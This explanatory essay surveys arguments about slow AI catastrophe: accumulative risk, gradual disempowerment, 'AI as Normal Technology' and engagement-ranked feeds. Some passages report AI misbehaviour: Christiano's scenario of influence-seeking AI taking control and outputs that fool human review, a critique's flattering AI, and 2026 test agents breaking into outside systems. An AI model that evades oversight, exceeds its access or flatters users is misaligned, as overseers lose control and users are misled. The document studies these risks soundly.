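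The threshold follows from the model's equations and is not an added assumption, so gradual substitution can cause a sharp collapse. Current performance is also a poor guide to how close the danger is, because a system can keep doing familiar tasks well while it loses the ability to handle new ones. But the model covers only one kind of capacity, and it does not show whether a whole society has such a threshold or where it might lie.

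### Why accidents might not bring a warning

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to question the common hope that a serious AI accident would frighten governments into action. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe several "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive the development of powerful AI. In one, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In another, people ban further development, perhaps after an accident, as accidents at nuclear power stations turned opinion against nuclear power.

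Vredenburgh doubts that either story works well for accumulative risk. If the danger comes from AI spread throughout the economy and government, it remains even if technical progress stops. Accidents may not help much, because a connected system can absorb many small failures before it reaches its tipping point.

Banking is Vredenburgh's main example. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual problems did not lead to stricter rules. This borrowing hid the weakness and tied the banks together. After the financial crisis, central banks made greater use of stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks societies need something similar for their dependence on AI, but the methods don't yet exist.

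The precautionary principle roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm, but it can miss risks that build up over many decisions. A regulator may approve a new tool because it has a clear benefit and adds only a tiny risk. After a thousand such decisions, each reasonable on its own, the total risk could be one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

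Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow dangers because it covers a very long period. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, they would not count that as a case in which technical limits had saved humanity. This keeps the model consistent, but it means that nobody could tell at the time whether those limits had made people safe. They also argue that regulators taking a precautionary approach should take into account how each year's use of AI makes the next year's harder to reverse. In principle the total risk would eventually become high enough to justify a ban, but they concede that it would be difficult in practice to know when.

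### How much of the case depends on misaligned narrow tools

Most of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's links have causes other than bad targets in narrow systems, although the accumulative case is often taken to be about such targets. The table sorts the links by the earlier definitions of misuse, structural harm and misalignment.

| Link | Main kind of cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Structural | Rivalry rewards speed over safety, even if every system works as intended. |
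| Great-power war | Structural | AI changes what states fear from one another, and people decide to fight. |
| Malicious use | Misuse | Someone wants the harm. |
| Emissions | Structural | Pollution is a side effect of the electricity supply, whatever target the AI has. |
| Surveillance | Misuse | The tools give a repressive government the control it wants. |
| Corporate lobbying | Structural | Wealth gives companies political influence, and people do the lobbying. |
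| Changed collective behaviour | Misalignment, mixed with misuse and structural causes | Ranking systems maximise engagement, a poor proxy for what is good for users or the public. |

Some of these rows are debatable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that the profit-driven goals of technology companies are often misaligned with those of society, but better-designed software would not change the companies' goals. Liu and colleagues describe economic and political processes in which legitimate goals are pursued in increasingly perverse ways. This resembles the proxy problem, but it can happen without AI.

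Only the information link clearly begins with a system optimising the wrong thing, and even there people make the harm worse. During the 2016 US election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency deliberately exploited features of Facebook's feed ranking to gather large groups of like-minded users and gradually make them more receptive to disinformation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram therefore has separate arrows into social media for malicious and unintended effects.

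MISTER is even less about narrow misalignment. Many of its harms come from criminals, propagandists and governments that use AI for their own ends. Its economic crisis requires systems that can maintain themselves and replace people in a large share of all jobs, which a tool that scores benefit claims cannot do. The trigger is an orchestrated attack, although Kasirzadeh does not say who is behind it. Such an attack seems less far-fetched after the agent incidents of 2026, but those involved general systems. The scenario's clearest narrow components are the recommendation systems that spread manipulative content and the trading algorithms that destabilise markets.

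This makes MISTER poor evidence for the specific claim that misaligned narrow tools could bring down a civilisation. It doesn't refute Kasirzadeh's broader hypothesis, which covers harms from AI of many kinds, whatever their cause.

A more limited version of that claim is still defensible. Narrow tools with bad targets could make a society more vulnerable, so that some other hazard does more damage. Social media feeds are the main candidate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a feed can keep showing a person a narrow range of views even when every post in it is acceptable. Ranking for engagement can produce this pattern without anyone intending it, and checks on individual posts would miss it. Li and colleagues caution that repetition and personalisation do not prove harm. A person's existing views affect what they choose to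 see, so researchers have to separate the feed's influence from the user's preferences.

Tools that optimise for efficiency could also contribute to collapse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that AI-driven optimisation could make essential systems such as food production less resilient, and that one model's error could spread when other models use its output. Suppose a supermarket chain trains a planning system to cut storage costs but doesn't include a target for keeping food in reserve. The system reduces spare stock, which saves money for years. When a flood closes the main road, the shops run out of food in two days instead of ten.

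In both cases the misaligned tool worsens a shock that comes from elsewhere. To cause collapse, the damage would also have to build up faster than people repaired it. A supermarket that runs out of food once can order more stock, but lost public trust in health officials may be much harder to restore before the next pandemic.

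## The case that general AI could displace people without a takeover

Some researchers accept that an AI catastrophe could be slow but doubt that narrow tools could cause it. They expect general AI to replace people in one role after another, usually because it does the work better or more cheaply. People could then permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any machine seizing power or any disaster striking. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

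### Christiano's world of good numbers

Christiano, who now warns of takeover, gave an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay describes two ways things could go wrong if developers never learn to build AI that tries to do what its creators want. In part two, AI systems that seek influence eventually take control. The scenario in part one doesn't require AI to seek influence, because it is the proxy problem applied to a whole society.

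Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A city can count reported burglaries much more easily than it can measure safety. If it trains AI systems to reduce the count, they might prevent burglaries, or they might make reporting one so tedious that victims give up. Today a journalist could find out which had happened. In Christiano's scenario, AI also runs much of the law, healthcare and business, and it supplies the information that people would use to check. GDP rises, recorded crime falls and people report more satisfaction with their lives, but the figures gradually stop measuring what they were meant to measure. Society gets better at improving the figures and loses the ability to notice or pursue anything they leave out. Most people never consider giving up the technology, because that would be a more extreme step than joining the Amish.

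In the discussion below the essay, Christiano argued that simple safety checks wouldn't solve this. Developers could train a system to do only things that people would find acceptable on video. The system would probably avoid killing anyone, but the videos would still look fine after society had gone badly wrong, because the problems would involve facts too complicated for people to follow.

Christiano also conceded that part one is misleading in one respect, since the period when people have lost much of their control but machines have not yet taken over might last only about a year. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that this period would be stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they could no longer do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control.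 On either account, part one is more like a stage on the way to takeover than a separate kind of catastrophe.

### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more independent argument that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions need people to pass them on. This gives people bargaining power, because workers can strike, taxpayers can leave the country, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

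General AI could remove institutions' need for people without any sudden jump in its abilities. As it improves, it becomes a competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including making decisions and keeping others company. Managers and officials come under pressure to use it, and rivals displace those who refuse. Institutions can then grow even if people don't do well.

All of this could happen without AI disobeying anyone. A system that follows a manager's instructions can still help the manager replace the staff. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that people could lose control of the future even if researchers solved the alignment problem. This is the main difference from Christiano's essay, in which the trouble begins because alignment is unsolved.

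Wages give people an income and, when they spend it, influence over what companies produce. If AI does most of the work, people who live on wages lose both. Companies might then find it more profitable to build power stations for other companies' data centres than homes for people who can't pay. Total output could rise quickly while a shrinking share of it served human needs.

The change could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots disempower their users in real conversations, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose a newspaper's columnists let a chatbot choose their arguments and publish five times as much as their rivals. Competition will favour these columnists if their columns still win readers, even if the columns no longer express what they value. People would still hold the jobs, but their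 values would have less effect on the work.

Harmful ideas in a culture have needed living people to spread them, so a movement that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would tend to die out. AI could keep such a movement going by producing its films, arguments and friendly companions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique of the paper, accepts this point and finds culture more worrying once human labour is no longer needed.

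For the state, the paper gives the example of a government that raises most of its money from taxes on AI profits. Suppose a government now gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If its schools fail or its workers strike, it soon runs short of money. If it instead got $90 of every $100 from taxes on AI companies, it could ignore both problems for much longer. AI could also do the work of the police and civil servants who might have refused an unjust order. The government might still hold elections, but it would have less to lose by ignoring the result or limiting voters' choices.

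States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future AI-funded state with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. They better illustrate how people can live comfortably with little political power. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, so the source of a state's money does not determine how it treats its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work, which a heavily automated state would not.

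The paper on token taxes proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to share the proceeds. If the government paid the money out, the tax could replace lost wages, but not the bargaining power that came with earning them. It would also make the government more dependent on AI companies for revenue.

### How each loss weakens the other defences

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't rely on one institution to repair another, because the same pressures affect all three. Voters could try to elect a government that protects jobs, or a popular movement could try to shame companies into keeping human staff. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more people and have more to spend next time. AI may also give governments new ways to influence what citizens believe,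 which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence politics and culture. Such power can fail, as it did when many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money. But those governments still had strong reasons to care about their citizens' health, including the cost of treating illness and the work lost to it. According to the argument, these reasons would weaken.

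*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role. It argues that culture forms the values people use to govern everything else, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics and then to bad regulation of the economy, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further. It treats the disputed effects of social media feeds on elections and trust as proof that this process has begun.

### Why a single-purpose tool is not enough

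A tool that does one job leaves people's other roles in society in place. If software replaces the caseworkers in a benefits office, the government still needs them to pay tax in their next jobs. They can still serve in the army, buy goods and refuse to cooperate. The software may harm claimants badly, but the government still has a reason to care whether its population can work.

Many narrow tools together could replace more people than any one of them, although each would do only the task it was built for. After earlier waves of automation, people moved into work that machines couldn't do, including jobs that had not existed before. General AI could leave people without such work because it could learn the new jobs too. Displacement depends on how much human work AI can do in total, so a large collection of specialised systems could have the same effect if companies could add new ones as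 fast as new jobs appeared. Replacing soldiers and builders would also require capable robots.

Christiano's scenario depends on breadth for a similar reason. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarises it as a world in which AI agents grow in "intelligence and generality" while they take on law enforcement, manufacturing and the running of companies. A single ranking system with a bad target can mislead its users, but people can check it against other sources unless AI systems run most of those too.

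Unlike on Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, the institutions may work very well by their own measures and never collapse.

### What 2026 added

The idea reached a wider audience in October 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) suggested in its headline that this danger might be the hardest to stop, and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) pointed out that Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario and give no probability, timetable or evidence that society is already losing control. According to Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but by "doom" he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could also happen in ways other than gradual displacement.

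Evidence from workplaces is much more modest. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This could be an early stage of displacement, but ordinary automation looks the same. The workers were still in charge of the machines, at least officially. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warned in August that this kind of supervision can become a formality, because people who approve an AI agent's actions all day may stop paying attention and may lose the skills they need to judge those actions.

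Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments would let the process continue because of policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises before less visible, long-term dangers. In Sahoo's scenario, governments rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Their information systems amplify whatever attracts attention, so money and staff go to the latest emergency. An economist who could have forecast a slow crisis is repeatedly pulled into urgent work and eventually leaves. With fewer such people, the government relies more on AI, and human expertise declines further. Below a critical level, rebuilding that expertise costs more than any government under pressure will pay. By then the AI systems have also locked in the values their designers chose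 decades earlier, and nobody has the expertise to challenge them.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions and reserving some attention for high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. These dates come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real governments. The model is more useful for explaining why a right of appeal might fail, since an appeal requires people who understand the decision. Sahoo's remedies include protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on some major decisions themselves, even if that is slower. Governments already shield some institutions, such as central banks, from short-term politics, so they are not always as short-sighted as the model assumes.

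### Would owners, voters or AI advisers stop it?

The main objection is that somebody with power would notice and act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* first argues that people would still receive all the income from a fully automated economy if they owned the machines. For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits. After full automation it might produce 1,000 units, all of them profit. Human owners would receive all of it, but anyone without shares or government support would receive nothing. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. Rich people would still choose which films and friendships to pay for, so AI could dominate the supply of culture without controlling demand.

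The critique makes a similar point about political leaders. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and a few dozen people control them. If alignment works, these people can ask a truthful AI adviser whether their policies will cost them their power, and they have strong reason to heed the answer. Because there are so few of them, they should also find it easier to agree on limits. The critique's guess is that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

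Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough for people to coordinate against it when each institution they could use is under pressure from the others, and when those who hold back lose to those who don't. Defenders of the paper illustrate this with two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but insists that its human members stay in charge. Team A wins because it accepted no such limit, but its human members are no longer in control.

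That reply is most convincing when losing is fatal, as in a war, and less convincing for companies. A shareholder whose company falls behind can buy shares in the winner, and can let AI make every business decision while still collecting the profits. But share ownership is a legal claim that has value only while courts and police enforce it, and in this scenario AI would increasingly do their work.

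Defenders also doubt that good advice would be enough. Presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the needs of the institutions they lead, and one who consulted people on every decision might lose the job. An AI adviser could tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform but refuse to help, because its makers had trained it never to undermine the authorities.

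The critique attempts its own stronger version of the argument, which drops the assumption that alignment works perfectly. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies have systems that do not seek power but don't quite serve their users either. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. They come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This could eventually disempower owners too. But, as in Shulman's objection, the flaws would have to last for years while very capable AI systems were available to help fix them.

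The argument is much stronger for people who own little, and the critique largely accepts it in their case. Duvenaud expects that if government payments became people's only income, many would feel forced to become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way to get ahead. They might also have to compete for resources with simulated beings that seemed more deserving.

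Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on whose influence counts. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but note that this number does not show how influence is divided among people. A world in which a few hundred owners decided everything might score high, even though almost everyone was powerless.

According to the critique, much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual change would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover. But if the argument from participation is right, people's bargaining power would decline while the evidence was becoming clear, and nobody yet knows which would happen faster.

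## The case that AI harms are serious but correctable

AI could do great harm without causing an existential catastrophe, if people notice the damage in time and repair it. The best-known case for expecting this is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to have profound effects, including some that nobody can foresee. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

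Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome but give no probabilities, which limits what their forecast implies about extinction. Someone could agree that an ordinary future is most likely and still put the chance of AI takeover at 10 per cent. They also decline to predict what would come after the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than it was in 2025.

### From invention to everyday use

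Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, and adoption is the decision to use one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, adds diffusion, the slower change in working methods, laws and habits that makes a product useful. Suppose researchers invent a model that reads X-rays well, a company builds it into a program for radiologists, and a hospital buys the program. The hospital must then decide who signs the reports and who is liable for a missed tumour, and a better model does little to speed up those decisions.

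AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, including for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from carelessly handing decisions to AI.

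They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. That figure is old, but Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians in November that people were still taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

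*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The group's *AI 2027* scenario describes a rapid rise to superintelligence.

Even if AI is adopted slowly, the delay offers little protection against people who want to do harm. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it gains much from AI, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their case on safety therefore needs arguments that don't depend on slow adoption.

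### How people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea of superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always gained power from tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who also have AI. Computers are far better than humans at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to allow such a large lead.

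Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no reason to give humans the greatest possible skill at tasks such as forecasting. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that this misses the point, because human ability isn't fixed by biology. A trained team with fairly simple software may already forecast almost as well as the available data allow. This is plausible for elections, which depend partly on chance, but less reassuring for tasks such as finding flaws in software, where people need AI to keep up and must be able to trust it.

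The other argument is that people can control a system without giving it the right goals. They can apply the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives a program only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts invoices, for instance, doesn't need access to payments. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident in training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request often doesn't reveal who sent it or why. A request to draft a polite email from a bank might come from the bank's marketing department or from a fraudster. They also doubt that a person should approve every action, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

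Their view of the main risks follows from this. They think AI accidents are better compared with nuclear power than with nuclear weapons. Harm from a power station falls on the people nearby, who turned against the technology in many countries, and there was no arms race to build reactors. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and they want research to reduce the uncertainty before governments take drastic steps. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a lower priority. Its objection is reasonable, because the risk could also be large and research may not resolve the uncertainty in time to act.

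If AI is a normal technology, slower harms matter more than an AI takeover. "AI as Normal Technology" lists harms including entrenched discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and the erosion of trust. Many of these also appear in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario. The disagreement is about whether institutions can respond, which depends on how well they repair damage while AI is changing them.

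### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 follow-up in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They define such action by three features: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

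They argue mainly against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, although this took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the basic methods are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To prevent the spread of dangerous AI, a government would have to license new models, then perhaps restrict published research or the movement of researchers. If a cheaper training method appeared anyway, a society that had relied on these restrictions would have few other defences.

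Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see governments invest in resilience. When computer worms spread across the early internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, improved browsers and installed security updates faster, rather than restricting computers. Anyone could use free automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, both of which would help even if an attacker never used AI.

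Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change to AI-assisted hacking won't be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Their most important concession is that resilience needs many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share warnings, which the US government is bad at. This is a serious difficulty for their whole position, because resilience protects people only if governments build it. They acknowledge this when they warn that policymakers who fail to invest may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

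### How the predictions fared in 2026

The economic predictions have held up fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson found average growth in US output, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising wages and employment even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In February 2026 they published an essay with Justin Curl in their newsletter on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. One reason, which they had given earlier, is that competition can absorb the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither is better off. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect change to take decades, so a few calm years are consistent with their forecast and also with many others.

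Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about safety look weaker. They wrote in the 2025 guide that risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests. OpenAI's failure to keep its test agents apart also casts doubt on the guide's claim that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

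A reasonable defence of external control is that ordinary security failures made these incidents possible, such as the mistake that left Claude connected to the internet, and engineers know how to fix those. Believers in external control would themselves recommend better isolation. But leading AI companies did not prevent these failures despite having skilled staff and strong reasons to be careful, so control may be possible in principle and still fail often in practice.

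Self-improvement is another weak point in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that repeatedly improves itself. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, though people still directed it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that self-improvement would not overcome outside obstacles such as regulation, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

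They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has become much more persuasive since then, which casts doubt on the second prediction but doesn't refute it, because a person can change their mind or give to charity without acting against their own interests.

The same events can fail to change either side's mind because the two sides disagree about what happens next. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology,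 but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a limited sample, but the question of recovery also separates Narayanan and Kapoor from people who fear takeover.

### Unreliable agents and rebuilt workplaces

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) accepts that AI takeover is unlikely for now but thinks that what makes it unlikely will cause a slower harm. He starts with Waymo, which spent over a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened a fully driverless service to the public. It first put them, with safety drivers, in a few Phoenix suburbs with new roads, a grid layout and sunny weather. The cars were reliable there, so they could stay on the road and collect the data that improved them. By June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per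 cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

Agents built on language models can attempt a very wide range of tasks but do many of them unreliably. A takeover would require a long series of actions, and small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time.

Unreliability offers only limited protection. Agents that fail too often for business use can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared what they learned, so one agent's failure did not end the attack. Unreliability protects people best when a mistake alerts someone who can step in.

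Skorburg expects the gap between capability and reliability to close, mostly because people will rebuild their work to suit AI. For example, a benefits office whose AI misreads claimants' accounts of their lives could replace interviews with a form of 40 fixed questions. The AI would then make fewer recorded errors, but a claimant whose situation didn't fit the form would have no way to explain it. After a few years, nobody at the office would know how to conduct an interview, and going back would be expensive.

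Narayanan and Kapoor see this slow reorganisation as the stage at which people can shape what AI does to them, while Skorburg sees it as the stage at which the damage happens. Both can be right, depending on who decides how to reorganise the work. Waymo's record suggests that fitting a system to a limited setting can make people safer. However, Waymo's passengers and regulators can count crashes, while statistics omit a claimant's lost chance to explain unless somebody chooses to measure it.

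### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics go further and say talk of extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to a poll of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, said the questions never specified how extinction would happen and that such vague ideas serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that the different concerns add to the reasons for caution.

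The best version of the criticism combines van Erven's complaint with a point about incentives. Legislators have limited time, and regulators can't do much about a danger if no one has explained how it would occur. When a hiring tool discriminates, by contrast, the victims can be identified and a company could pay for the damage. An article in The Wire Science suggests that AI companies prefer to discuss hypothetical threats because dealing with present harms would cost them more. That may explain why some executives talk about extinction, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

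Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" policy conversations in September 2026. One trigger was the Hugging Face attack. Because that was an actual break-in at a company, hypothetical and present harms are harder to separate than they were when critics first made this argument.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce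 their concern about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the idea that one fear displaces another in people's minds. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating it as settling the matter. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on takeover research cannot spend the same million on auditing welfare software. A parliament that devotes a month to one bill has a month less for others. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of several years of coverage on ministers, donors and editors. To test the claim about resources, researchers would need to track budgets and legislative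 agendas and estimate what would have happened without the warnings about extinction.

The warnings may also be less powerful than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public in a lasting way, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as legislative measures that people on both sides support. When they wrote in 2026, the US federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them. Competition for attention between the two causes can't easily explain this, because the measures would serve both. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a government that struggles to carry out ordinary policy of any kind.

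## Have engagement-ranked feeds damaged democratic politics?

Social media feeds are the most studied case of a narrow system that may be misaligned on a large scale. They are also the information link in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of routes from existing AI to catastrophe. For feeds to have damaged democratic politics, ranking systems would have to show people something other than what they value, and this would have to change their political views or behaviour enough to weaken institutions such as parliaments and elections. There is fairly good evidence that X's ranking system has served its users badly on politics. The evidence that feeds change political attitudes is mixed, and there is little evidence of lasting harm to institutions.

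### How a ranker orders posts

When someone opens a feed, the platform gathers a pool of possible posts and a ranking system, or ranker, puts them in order. An engagement ranker does this by predicting what the user will do with each post. Twitter, now called X, published its formula in 2023, and Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Machine-learning models estimate how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it and so on. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

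score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Each p is a prediction about one kind of behaviour. The models learn to make these predictions from users' past behaviour, and people at the company choose the weight, w, for each one. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

X's current ranker makes about sixty predictions per post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to code that X published in 2026, the weights on these predictions include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second of viewing. Replies are rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to have much effect on the score. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that X values a reply ten times as much as a like.

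Suppose two posts compete for the top of Ana's feed. In Post A, a reporter she follows clearly explains the town's school budget. In Post B, a politician she doesn't follow insults her party. The predictions here are invented, but the weights are X's.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana likes it | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that Ana replies | 1% | 8% |
| Expected viewing time | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
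| Score | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.27 | 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.49 |

If asked, Ana would say she wanted more posts like A. Post B ranks first because she might write an angry reply, and the formula counts that the same as a reply written out of fascination. X also cuts scores by a quarter for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but B still ranks first at 0.37.

Negative feedback can correct this. X gives a weight of −234 to the chance that a user will report a post, so even a 0.1 per cent chance would put B behind A. But people can dislike a post without thinking it breaks any rules, and Ana may have no reason to report a politician for being rude.

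### Do feeds show people what they value?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether a real ranker makes this kind of mistake. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranker would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts from both sets in random order.

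Overall, people liked the ranker's choices slightly better than the chronological set. But for political posts, the part of the feed that matters for democratic institutions, they were less likely to want what the ranker had picked. Of the political posts it chose, 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological set. People also said that the ranker's posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

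Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what people said they wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less hostile, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents hardly fell. A feed that followed its users' wishes more closely might therefore be more pleasant to read but also more one-sided, so it could still be misaligned with what a democracy needs.

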